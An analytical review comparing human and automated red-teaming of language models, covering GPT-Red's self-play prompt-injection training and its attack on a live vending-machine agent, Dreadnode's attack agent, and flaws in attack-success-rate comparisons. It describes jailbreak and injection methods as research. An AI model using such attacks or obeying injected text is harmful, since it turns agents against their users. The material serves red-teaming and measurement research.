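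The paper attributes the manual advantage to creative challenges, where a person can jump to a promising idea, and gives the example of a user who extracted a flag in 12 messages by recasting the request as a game. In the comparison by challenge type, however, manual solutions were faster by a median of 13 minutes on challenges that called for systematic exploration, which ought to suit a program. Automated solutions were faster by 12 minutes where the target model was connected to another system, such as a database. The paper's example of such a challenge is popcorn, with reported times of 82 minutes for automation and 167 for manual work, but its table of results shows no manual solutions to popcorn. People were often faster on some puzzles, but the data don't establish that creativity was the reason.

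### Language models working alone

Dreadnode's next study, *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), avoided the problem of users choosing their own method. It gave 70 Crucible challenges to language models acting as agents, which could run code, read the result and decide what to do next. Each agent received the same description and starter code as a human user, and nearly all the models had ten runs at every challenge, with up to 100 steps per run.

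Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving 43 of the 70 challenges at least once and succeeding in 46.9% of its runs. The leading models succeeded on about half of the prompt injection challenges, but no model exceeded 26% on challenges that involved breaking into a connected system or reconstructing a model's training data. The best model that the paper counts as truly open source solved seven challenges. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are probably a lower bound on what agents can do now.

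This is better evidence of a program's ability than the Crucible logs, because a weak agent couldn't drop out or choose its challenges. But it has no matching group of people. Dawson and colleagues report that agents took minutes to solve challenges that took people hours or days, and were more than 5,000 times faster on hard ones. If the human times run from first message to solution, as in the earlier study, they include sleep, meals and days when the user was doing something else. Agents are surely faster, but the ratio would then partly reflect time that people didn't spend on the challenge.

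### GPT-Red, an attacker trained by self-play

The programs that people outperformed in 2024 were mostly existing models following a fixed procedure. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a model trained specifically to attack. Wallace and colleagues trained it from GPT-5.5 with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards. They used about as much computing power as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models.

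The training was a form of self-play, in which the attacker and a group of target models improve against each other. A round works roughly like this:

1. The system selects a target model and an ordinary task, such as searching a user's documents, along with a harmful action for GPT-Red to cause.
2. GPT-Red sees part of the situation, typically the user's latest message and the one item it may alter, such as a search result or an email.
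3. It drafts an attack, tries it on the target model, reads what happened and revises the draft, within a limited number of queries.
4. It submits a final version. Automated checks give it no reward if the attack breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker could not reach.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the final attack causes the harmful action. The target model earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.

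The variety of target models mattered. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single target model, it often settled on one narrow kind of attack, as DeepMind's attacker had in 2022. With several target models, it had to look for the weaknesses of each. In one experiment, they trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed models, then tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular models.

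OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on tasks outside its training. In one test, GPT-Red tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. It could choose which scenario to attack next and apply what it had learned from earlier ones. An untrained GPT-5.5 with the same tools did about as well on the easy scenarios but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red continued to make progress.

In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation before attacking the real system. It then got the price of an expensive item cut to 50 cents, had a new item worth over $100 ordered and offered for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. Because the target was a live system, the test was more realistic than most benchmarks, although few real attackers would have such a close copy to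 practise on.

### How GPT-Red compares with people

The main comparison uses OpenAI's copy of the prompt injection competition that Gray Swan ran in 2025. Wallace and colleagues reported in their announcement post that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

The 13% human figure for GPT-5.1 would be surprisingly low if it meant the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded, because competitors broke Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the lowest success rate per attempt, in 35% of its scenarios. The technical paper calls the figure an average ASR, so it may be an average over individual human attacks. Participants could try an attack freely before submitting it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues counted 67,634 submissions across all the models, of which 8,648 (12.8%) succeeded. The similarity to 13% may be a coincidence, but it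 shows how an average over submissions could be near 13% even if people had collectively broken many more scenarios.

The conditions also differed. GPT-Red had a single known target and could spend all its effort on it, while the competitors faced 13 models under random names and could switch between them at any time. OpenAI's software could also show GPT-Red the probabilities that the target model assigned to its words, whereas the competitors saw the agent's response and could request a verdict on it. GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI's past models, possibly including GPT-5.1, although the scenarios were new to it.

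The same test included GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. When it wrote a single attack without testing it on the target model, its average success rate was about the same as the human average. It did considerably better when it could test and revise. An ordinary leading model can therefore now write prompt injections about as well as the average competition entry, so special training is less essential than the headline result suggests. The best competitors, however, were far above average.

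Wallace and colleagues add in a footnote that the result does not make GPT-Red universally better than human red-teamers, who might find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. In the test, the competition's designers had already chosen each scenario, the harmful action and where the attack would go, so GPT-Red supplied only the text of the attack.

OpenAI ran these tests itself and, understandably, does not plan to release GPT-Red, so other teams can't rerun the comparison. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the results "very promising", but she was commenting on OpenAI's findings, not checking them.

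The article also bears on OpenAI's claim that GPT-Red discovers new attacks. The main example is a class of prompt injection that imitates the target model's own reasoning notes. After publication, researchers unconnected to OpenAI told the magazine they had devised a very similar attack at around the same time. Their work was part of a winning entry in a contest OpenAI launched in August 2025 to find flaws in one of its open models. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found the attack before the team first described its own in a blog post, but it has updated its paper to acknowledge the team's work.

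Regardless of who was first, a program apparently arrived independently at an idea good enough to help win a contest among human experts. But people found the idea too, using far less computing power, so it isn't an example of a failure that only automation could find.

### Testing again after every update

An automated attacker can also repeat the same test on each new model. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack successive models, starting with GPT-5.3, in its copy of the competition. Its success rate fell with each release, to below 4% against GPT-5.6. Bringing hundreds of competitors back for each release would have been slow and expensive, and the group would have been different each time.

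GPT-Red was used to test GPT-5.6, but it had also generated attacks used to train that model. Earlier models were trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. A low success rate for GPT-Red could therefore mean that GPT-5.6 resists prompt injection in general, or that it has learned to recognise the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to produce.

OpenAI tried to distinguish between the two possibilities by keeping some material out of training, including the more successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, a large improvement on earlier models but much less than the 4% figure would lead readers to expect. It also resisted every human-written attack in the competition's dataset, after OpenAI corrected one grading error. However, those attacks were months old and nobody had revised them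 for the new model, so a new group of people who could adapt their attacks would be a harder test.

### Dreadnode's agent and the cost of setting up a test

Much of the work in automated red-teaming comes before the first attack, when someone has to choose methods, write code and connect the target model to a judge. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent from Dreadnode that does this work. The operator types an objective in ordinary English, and the agent picks from more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of transforming a message, writes and runs the script, and sorts the results by severity.

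The demonstration used Llama Scout, a model from Meta, and 68 goals involving harmful content or bias. The agent used three published attacks (TAP, Crescendo and a relative of TAP called GAP), with four transformations and without any. It carried out 674 attacks, consisting of 7,727 trials, in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code. Dheekonda and colleagues report an 85% success rate.

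The 85% success rate is too high by any ordinary definition of success. It equals 573 "findings" divided by 674 attacks, but the paper also classifies those attacks as 401 full successes, 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. If each attack produced at most one finding, at least 152 findings came from attacks that the target model refused. These are probably the 152 findings that the paper lists as low severity. Full successes made up 59.5% of attacks, or 62.5% with partial successes included.

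The rates for each method don't fit the total either. Dheekonda and colleagues report 100% for Crescendo, 100% for GAP and 96% for TAP, but their overall rate is lower than all three, which is impossible if the rates count the same thing. The separate rates may count goals while the total counts attacks. The same Moonshot AI model also served as both attacker and judge, although HarmBench's developers recommend a separate judge for the final count. The software lets people review and correct its verdicts, and Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can overstate severity.

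The target model, Llama Scout, was also fairly easy to attack, with a reported success rate of 80% even without any transformation. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* points out that Llama Scout is a mid-size open model from April 2025, and that success against it is weak evidence of how attacks would fare against current leading systems.

The three-hour run time is a more persuasive argument for automation than the success rate, because few people could set up and run 674 attacks in an afternoon, regardless of the quality of the results. However, the paper includes no timed comparison with people doing the same job to support the reduction "from weeks to hours" in its title. Dheekonda and colleagues expect a full assessment, with all the attacks and kinds of harm, to take days.

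Reviewing the findings would also take up some of the saved time. The demonstration produced 232 findings that the software rated critical. Reading them at five minutes each would take a person over 19 hours, more than six times as long as the attacks took. It would also expose that person to the material that automation was supposed to keep from them.

Like other automated attackers, the agent refuses some work. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the model running it may treat the operator's objective as a harmful request and decline to build the test. Models with strong safety training tend to do this on sensitive subjects such as self-harm or weapons, which is why the team chose Moonshot AI's model as attacker and judge. Such an agent could therefore leave gaps where a developer most wants to know how the target model behaves.

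### Can programs adapt as people do?

The best automated red-teaming programs can now change course after a failed attempt. Wallace and colleagues tested the value of this, using a model without special training as the attacker. One version made a series of independent attempts at each goal, and the other read each response before trying again. With the same number of queries, the version that could revise succeeded more often, so its advantage came from using earlier responses rather than from making extra attempts. Its lead grew as the number of queries rose.

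People do more than revise attacks, however, and most of the successful human attacks in the Scale AI study took several turns. GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks and on getting models to produce forbidden content than on prompt injection, and MIT Technology Review reports that it is not very good at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation. Its success in the competition scenarios, where each attack was a single planted text, does little to weaken the Scale AI result. In later work by Nasr and colleagues, a program completely broke one of the Scale AI defences, which is better evidence that automation can catch up with people there.

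People also decide what to attack. People wrote the scenarios GPT-Red worked on, and Dreadnode's agent chose among already published methods. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, deception that depends on context, and new kinds of system with little history of attacks. This is his opinion, since Dreadnode has not formally compared its agent with experts, but it goes against his commercial interest.

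OpenAI's human red-teamers still find attacks that GPT-Red misses, and the company sometimes uses GPT-Red to search for all the variations of one of these attacks. A person might produce a dozen variations before losing patience, and a safeguard that stops those could still fail on another. GPT-Red can therefore be valuable in this role without a person's imagination.

Most testers cannot get an attacker as capable as GPT-Red, though. OpenAI keeps it separate from its public products, and Chris Choquette-Choo, one of its creators, told MIT Technology Review that training a rival would not be easy. An outside team has to rely on public models, which may refuse to write attacks, or on a catalogue of known attacks. The objection that programs lack human adaptability is still fairly strong for such a team.

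## The case that attack success rates often cannot be compared

Advocates of human red-teaming cite the Scale AI experiment, and advocates of automation cite the Crucible data. Both arguments rest on a gap between two attack success rates (ASRs). Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that an ASR is good evidence about an attacker or a model only under conditions that published comparisons often fail to meet.

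### What a success rate estimates

The argument starts with a medical example. Suppose 65% of patients who received a new treatment are alive three years later, compared with 40% of those who received the standard one. These rates accurately describe the patients in the trial, but a doctor who calls the new treatment better is making a claim about other patients, for whom the rates are only estimates. If the researchers had instead measured survival after two years in one group and three in the other, the rates would not be comparable, however many patients took part.

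An attack success rate (ASR) estimates a probability, and that probability depends on the attacker's goals, the constraints on the attacker and the criterion for success. A tester who changes any of these estimates a different quantity, even if both results appear in a paper as "ASR".

Chouldechova and colleagues derive two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the two underlying probabilities. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately measures its own probability. They regard the first as necessary and the two together as sufficient.

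Neither condition requires identical procedures. Someone testing how often a product produces toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but can still compare the results if both tests use the same definition of toxic speech. Conversely, a tester can run the same benchmark on two versions of a model and get incomparable results if the developer trained the newer version on the benchmark's questions.

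Even a more specific name for a success rate can refer to different calculations. Two well-known papers report a "Top-1" ASR, but one apparently counts a goal as achieved if any variant of the attack achieves it, while the other reports the highest rate achieved by a single variant. If three variants each succeeded on a different third of the goals, the first rule would give 100% and the second 33%.

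### How extra attempts raise the rate

If an attacker makes K independent attempts, each with probability p of success, all K fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The same formula applies to K independent attackers who each try once. With p = 0.01, one attempt gives a 1% chance of success and 90 attempts give about 60%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a large difference of this kind in a 2023 paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. The paper reported an ASR against Llama 2 13B Chat of 89% for the new method and 31% for GCG, the search program that uses a model's internal parameters. It concluded that the new method was more effective.

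For each goal, Generation Exploitation collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated it. GCG refined its attack over 500 steps, but the researchers took only one response to the final version. An attack with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed about 98% of the time in 392 tries, so the gap between 89% and 31% is weak evidence that one method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a more even test would also count GCG as successful if any of 392 versions it produced along the way succeeded.

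They then reran the Generation Exploitation experiment, taking 49 responses per goal under every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate of a single response stayed near 20% under almost all settings and rose only when the word choice was most random. (The rate rose more on the smaller 7B model.) But the best-of-49 rate climbed steadily as the settings became more random.

A simplified example shows how both can be true. If a model always complies with two goals out of ten and never with the other eight, a single response succeeds 20% of the time on average, and 49 responses per goal still achieve only 20% of the goals. If a model instead complies one time in five on every goal, the single-response average is also 20%, but 49 responses per goal achieve practically all of them. More random settings moved the real model towards the second pattern. Nobody can convert a published single-response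 rate into a best-of-K rate by putting the average into the formula, because the result depends on how the chances of success vary between goals.

### Asking again without an attack

If extra attempts help this much, an attack that uses 50 attempts should be judged against 50 repetitions of the unmodified request. A 2024 comparison of 17 attacks allowed each attack about 50 attempts per goal but only one for its baseline, the unmodified request.

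Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the same 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, a very high setting for how randomly the model picks its words. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 responses counted as a success. The best attack in the 2024 comparison had achieved 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%.

The two figures come from different judges, although the team expected the judges to agree on most responses. The high temperature is a bigger worry, because models tend to ramble when it is that high, and a judge may have accepted some nonsense as harmful. The 83% is therefore a good reason to demand a better baseline, but it doesn't prove that the 17 attacks were useless.

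Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat each of 50 harmful requests 100 times. In their main benchmark, with one response per request, none of the unmodified requests had succeeded. With 100 responses, 50% succeeded according to a language model acting as judge, and about 42% according to an informal check by one of the researchers. Repetition therefore also raises success rates at ordinary settings. This matters for safety because a model that refuses a request once may still comply with it later.

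### Rankings that change with the budget

Giving every attack the same budget solves part of the problem, but the ranking can still depend on the size of that budget. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reran 11 attacks and gave each the same limit on calls to the target model, counting every response, including refusals. It compared TAP, in which an attacker model develops and prunes a tree of candidate messages, with Best-of-N, which sends randomly altered copies of a request. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100.

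Both rankings are correct, but they apply to attackers who can make different numbers of calls. An attacker may get only five calls from a company that suspends suspicious accounts, while someone with a downloaded copy of the model can make thousands. The order at 100 calls also varies by target model. Against GPT-4o, TAP was still ahead by 85.0% to 54.5%. He and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a curve of the success rate at every number of calls, instead of one figure at the end.

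A shared limit on calls to the target model still leaves other resources unequal. Best-of-N uses no attacker model, whereas TAP uses one repeatedly between calls to the target. He et al. counted attacker and target calls separately and found no program that used few of both. They acknowledge that their measure leaves out message length, the price of access and the work of writing attack templates by hand, and that it does not yet cover multi-turn attacks.

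Nguyen and colleagues saw a larger reversal on Vicuna 7B, an open model, when they changed the budgets of two attacks. At first, the rewriting attack ran five separate searches of up to five revisions each and succeeded on 64% of goals, while DeepInception had one response per goal and succeeded on 32%. When they cut rewriting to a single search of up to five revisions and allowed DeepInception five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%, turning rewriting's lead of 32 percentage points into a deficit of 50.

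The number of responses cannot fully explain the change in ranking. Rewriting also went from five starting points to one, which may matter more than the number of revisions because each revision builds on the one before. Nguyen and colleagues changed both together and say they cannot separate the two effects. Both versions of the test are still reasonable, and a reader who saw only one would misjudge how stable the ranking was.

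### Three kinds of judge

Identical goals and budgets do not make two rates comparable if the judges differ. The three main kinds of automated judge have different weaknesses.

A keyword judge searches a response for refusal phrases. It takes little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same text, but it only detects whether those phrases are absent.

Classifiers that recognise unsafe text are commonly built on language models, as Llama Guard is. According to *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), these classifiers are slow, and developers have to retrain them as styles of attack change.

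A model judge is a general language model with written instructions for scoring. It can take context into account, and its operator can change the criterion by editing the instructions, but running it on many thousands of responses is expensive. The version that Nguyen and colleagues used first checks whether the response is a refusal, which scores zero. It rates any other response from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is. In the published method, these ratings combine into a score between 0 and 1, and the attack succeeds only if the score is above 0.5. A response rated 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5 and fails, but one more point on either scale would make it pass.

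Nguyen and colleagues applied one judge of each kind to eight attacks on three open models, with 50 goals per model. The rates below combine the three models.

| Attack | Keyword judge | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
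| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation had the highest success rate of the eight attacks under the keyword judge and the lowest under the model judge. The researchers found that 31 of Vicuna's 50 final responses merely translated the request back into English. The keyword judge counted these responses as successes because they contained no refusal, but they give an attacker nothing useful.

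Neither judge was consistently stricter than the other, so readers cannot simply adjust for strictness. The classifier passed far more translation attacks than the model judge did, but it passed none of the 150 DeepInception attacks, while the model judge passed 56.

The experiment used only fifty goals and small, mostly old target models, and the team neither repeated it in full nor tested the differences for statistical significance. The same Qwen3 model that served as the final judge also helped to produce two of the attacks, and nobody has checked its verdicts systematically against human ones. The researchers also still need to verify the code that selected and scored the responses. The rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to which attack is best, but the fall from 96.0% to 2.7% is much too large for these problems to explain, particularly since the translated requests account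 for so much of it.

### Different criteria and different errors

Two judges can disagree about whether an attack succeeded without either being wrong, because they may define success differently. In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) scored the same multi-turn attacks on six leading models by two criteria. The lenient criterion, which required only one item of usable detail, gave success rates between 97.6% and 100%. The strict one, which required complete and real instructions, gave rates between 66.7% and 78.6%. The test had only one goal for each of seven kinds of harm, so the exact rates mean little. But a company that wants no usable detail to get out could defend using the lenient figure, and a company that worries only about complete instructions could defend using the strict one. Partly for this reason, Shen and colleagues do not compare their rates with those of earlier papers.

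Model judges can also differ when they follow the same instructions. *MUSE* (2026), which presents a platform for safety testing, compares GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 as judges of 190 turns from multi-turn attacks. They agreed on 83.7% of the turns, but GPT-4o found that the target model had complied in 12.1% of turns and GPT-5.2 in only 4.7%. In all 14 disagreements about compliance, GPT-4o found compliance and GPT-5.2 did not. An agreement rate can hide a difference like this because most of the agreement may be on obvious refusals.

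To see how a judge's errors affect the ASR, suppose the tester has settled on a criterion and takes one response per goal. Let a be the true success rate. The judge catches some share of the real successes, its true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly passes some share of the failures, its false positive rate (FPR). The reported successes are the real ones that the judge catches plus the failures it lets through, so on average

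**ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)**

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable (a = 0.5) and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. With 100 responses per system, their figures work out as follows.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes that the judge catches | 38 (TPR 0.76) | 45 (TPR 0.90) |
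| Failures that the judge wrongly passes | 8 (FPR 0.16) | 15 (FPR 0.30) |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Reported ASR | 46% | 60% |

System B looks considerably less safe, although the only difference is in the mistakes the judge makes. Readers would not learn this from a paper that reported "80% accuracy on both systems".

The formula also shows that an imperfect judge can still rank two systems correctly if its TPR and FPR are the same for both. The reported gap then equals the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With the judge's rates for System B, a true gap of 20 percentage points would be reported as 12. The reported ASRs would still be unreliable as absolute figures, especially when the true rate is low. With the same rates, the judge would report an ASR of 30% for a defence that stopped every attack.

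### Do judges really make different errors on different systems?

Chouldechova and colleagues collect several signs that judges' errors vary between models. In an earlier study, judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely, which was rare in other models, as compliance. The same study reported attack success rates of 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% for Claude Haiku with a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the order reversed, to 36% for Sonnet and 64% for Haiku.

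More direct evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares the verdicts of four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to unmodified requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

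The title somewhat overstates the problem. To save labour, the study had people label only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This excludes all the plain refusals, which judges presumably get right, so the study measures how judges perform on difficult cases, not their overall error rate. The labellers also rated whether a response attempted to comply, regardless of whether its instructions would work.

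The effect on rankings could still be serious. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR of all the attacks, but the lowest after each rate was multiplied by the share of flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per goal in these experiments, which gives a judge many opportunities to make a mistake.

The budget and the judge can therefore distort a result together. He and colleagues found that Best-of-N overtook TAP at 100 calls, using Llama Guard 4 as the judge. Some of the late gains may have been false successes like those the human labels revealed, although the two studies used different judges, so the size of the effect might differ.

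A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. For one response per goal, rearranging the formula gives a = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR), which is 0.5 for both systems in the example. The error rates have to be measured against human labels, separately for each combination of attack and target model. Adding more automated judges is not a substitute for those labels, because on some goals in *A Coin Flip for Safety* the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

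### Goals that nobody should count

Even a perfect judge would not make up for a poorly chosen list of goals. The 2024 comparison of 17 attacks took its categories from the usage policies of AI companies. It reported that attacks in the category "Political Activities" succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such activities.

Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with the policy that was probably in force at the time. They concluded that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be allowed. Many of the requests asked whether the model could do something forbidden, and a model that answers "yes, tell me more" has not yet done it. A high success rate on these requests is therefore weak evidence that the model is unsafe.

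The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of harm. If a model fails on 60% of the goals about fraud and 30% of those about weapons, it may be more willing to help with fraud, or the fraud requests may simply be milder. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to testing one subject at beginner level and another at graduate level. They see no principled way in current practice to match the difficulty. The comparison would make sense if the goals were a sample of what users ask, because the rates would then describe how often each kind of failure occurs in use.

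### People and programs have no common budget

Both conditions are hard to meet when comparing human and automated attackers. Suppose a person spends 30 minutes on a goal and sends 15 messages in two conversations, while a program spends five minutes and sends 300 messages in 60 conversations. The person has six times as much time, but the program sends 20 times as many messages and starts 30 times as many conversations. There is no way to convert between these units, so it is unclear which attacker has the larger budget.

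He and colleagues call one attack better than another if it reaches the same success rate with no more of any resource and less of at least one, so the comparison doesn't require converting resources into a common unit. By that standard, people would beat a program if they achieved as many goals in fewer minutes, with fewer messages and at lower cost. The published comparisons are less clear-cut. On Crucible, for instance, people made far fewer attempts than programs but also solved a smaller share of the puzzles.

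Crucible meets the second condition unusually well because of its cryptographic check, but it fails the first because users had no fixed budget. In the Scale AI experiment, people and programs had the same goals but not the same budget. The judge is also a concern in tests of harmful content like that one, because long human conversations and the odd strings that some programs produce elicit different kinds of reply, and a judge may well make different errors on them.

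A tester could avoid the search for a common unit by basing the limits on the decision the test is meant to inform. For example, a company might want to know what an outsider with a week and $1,000 could get its product to do. People and programs would then get the same time and money, and could divide them between messages, restarts and thinking as they liked. If these limits favoured programs, that would be a useful finding for a company worried about cheap attacks, not a flaw in the test.

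### What a single failure can prove

Much red-teaming doesn't require measuring a success rate. If a developer claims that its model never gives out a certain kind of instruction, one transcript of the model doing so refutes the claim, however many messages the attacker sent. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of work an "existence proof" and explicitly exclude it from their criticism. Engineers can study the transcript and repair the weakness without knowing how common it is. A person can also check one transcript properly, but not the hundreds of thousands of responses behind some success rates.

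This reply is correct, and it means that much of the evidence for both human and automated red-teaming remains valid. In the Scale AI experiment, people broke defences that had resisted the programs, and GPT-Red manipulated the prices of a working vending machine. But existence proofs can't rank anything. Competitors in the large prompt injection contest found at least one successful attack against each of the 13 models, so by that measure the most and least resistant models were equal.

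Some differences between rates remain after allowing for error. Suppose a test takes one response per goal, and its judge catches at least 70% of real successes and wrongly counts at most 20% of failures as successes. A reported ASR of 75% then means a true rate of at least 69%, and a reported 10% means at most 14%. Judge error can't explain a gap that large, although a difference in budget still could. But the same judge could easily produce a ten-point gap between identical systems.

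It is also unclear how common bad comparisons are. Chouldechova and colleagues base their claim that attack success rates often cannot be compared on examples from widely cited papers and their impression of the literature, rather than a count. Their examples do show that the errors can be large enough to change a paper's conclusion, and that reviewers and readers have missed them.

### What to fix before the first attack

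Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often cannot repair a bad comparison afterwards unless they have kept very detailed records. Their recommendations and those of Nguyen and colleagues overlap a great deal. Applied to a comparison between people and programs, they would have a team settle the following in advance:

- *The claim.* The team writes down which attackers, target models and goals its conclusion is supposed to cover, and whether a success means any failure to refuse, some useful help or complete instructions.
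- *The goals.* Somebody checks that a model which complied with each request really would break the stated rule. Both sides then attack the same list.
- *The budget.* The team sets the limits and the rule for stopping, including the values that a software framework would otherwise supply by default. It records minutes, messages, restarts, calls to other models and money separately, and reports how success grows with each.
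- *The baseline.* The unmodified request gets as many attempts as the attack, with the same settings.
- *The judge.* Neither side uses the final judge to guide its attacks. People label a sample of responses from each combination of attacker and target model, without knowing whether a person or a program wrote the attack, and the team publishes the error rates for each combination.
- *The calculation.* The team states whether it will count goals or attempts, and how it will deal with chance variation between runs.

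Labelling would probably take the most time. With two kinds of attacker, three target models and 100 labelled responses for each combination, people would have to read 600 responses, which would take 50 hours at five minutes each. The easiest precaution is to save every response along with its position in the sequence of attempts. Other researchers could then apply a different judge, set a lower limit on attempts, or calculate success per attempt instead of per goal, without repeating the attacks.

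## Which approach covers more kinds of failure

A team that has saved every response can also identify the kinds of failure it found, which an attack success rate (ASR) does not measure. Advocates of automation are most confident about this kind of coverage, because a program can make many more attempts than a person. Advocates of human testing reply that a program searches only where somebody has directed it. Which side is right depends largely on what the tester counts.

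### Harms, tactics and parts

Suppose a bank's website has a chatbot that can look up accounts and read documents that customers upload. Its failures might be grouped by harm (advice on fraud, leaked personal data), by tactic (role play, translation) and by the part of the system involved (the reply filter, the document reader, the account database). A single successful attack counts in all three groupings, since it causes a harm, uses a tactic and works through a part of the system.

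Eight kinds of harm, six kinds of tactic and five parts make 240 combinations. A person who holds 40 conversations, each testing one combination, leaves at least 200 untested, whereas a program could try every combination many times. But somebody has to write the three lists first, and testing all 240 combinations will not reveal that the team forgot a sixth part.

Some combinations are also not worth testing. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* points out that a small model may be unable to read an elaborately encoded message, so attacking it with one would probably waste resources. Microsoft's red team, whose work the paper describes, starts from the damage a product could do and works back to the ways an attacker might cause it.

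### What the measures miss

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of failure categories in which at least one attack succeeded. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this measure with six categories. Its software scores every response from 0 to 1 in each category, and a category counts as reached if its highest score passes a threshold.

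This measure and the ASR can rank two methods in opposite orders. In the following hypothetical test, each method is tried on ten goals for each of six kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Goals achieved by method A | Goals achieved by method B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 10 | 4 |
| Harassment | 10 | 4 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 5 |
| Privacy | 7 | 3 |
| Weapons | 0 | 2 |
| Self-harm | 0 | 3 |
| **ASR** | **60%** | **35%** |
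| **Categories reached** | **4 of 6** | **6 of 6** |

A developer who chose method A for its higher attack success rate might conclude that the model was safe on weapons and self-harm, where method B found five failures.

Counting categories has its own weakness, because a single success is enough for a category to count as reached. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of failed attacks, independently each time, a method that fails on all ten goals in a category has a 65% chance of appearing to reach it. A method that always fails would, on average, appear to reach about four of the six categories. The result also depends on how the tester defines the categories, since merging weapons and self-harm would give method A four out of five.

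Counting distinct successful goals is more detailed, and one false success distorts the result less. But ten goals may be ten phrasings of nearly the same request, and the count cannot exceed the number of goals on the list.

A third measure compares the texts of the attacks and doesn't require anyone to define categories. A language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Distance is 1 minus similarity. If the average distance between successful attacks is large, the attacks are presumably varied.

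The average distance between successful attacks can fall when a method finds more of them. Suppose a method finds two attacks 0.9 apart, then a third that is 0.1 from the first and 0.9 from the second. The average over the three pairs drops to 0.63, even though the method still found the first two. Embeddings also tend to reflect subject matter more than technique. If one trick works for fraud, poisons and stalking, the three attacks would look diverse even if a single fix would stop them all.

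### Writing test cases from a taxonomy

Without guidance, automated attackers tend to repeat whatever works, as DeepMind's did in 2022. One remedy is to choose the attack topics in advance. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, started from eight broad kinds of risk, including privacy, crime and misinformation. They adopted an existing taxonomy of nearly 600 descriptive terms for bias, then had GPT-4 produce similar taxonomies for the other seven risks, for a total of 2,255 terms under 71 headings.

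Another model, GPT-3.5, wrote questions about these terms in six styles, such as a direct request, a role play or a moral dilemma. The program favoured the terms it had used least, so that the questions would be evenly spread. It produced about 128,000 questions, or nine to ten for each combination of term and style.

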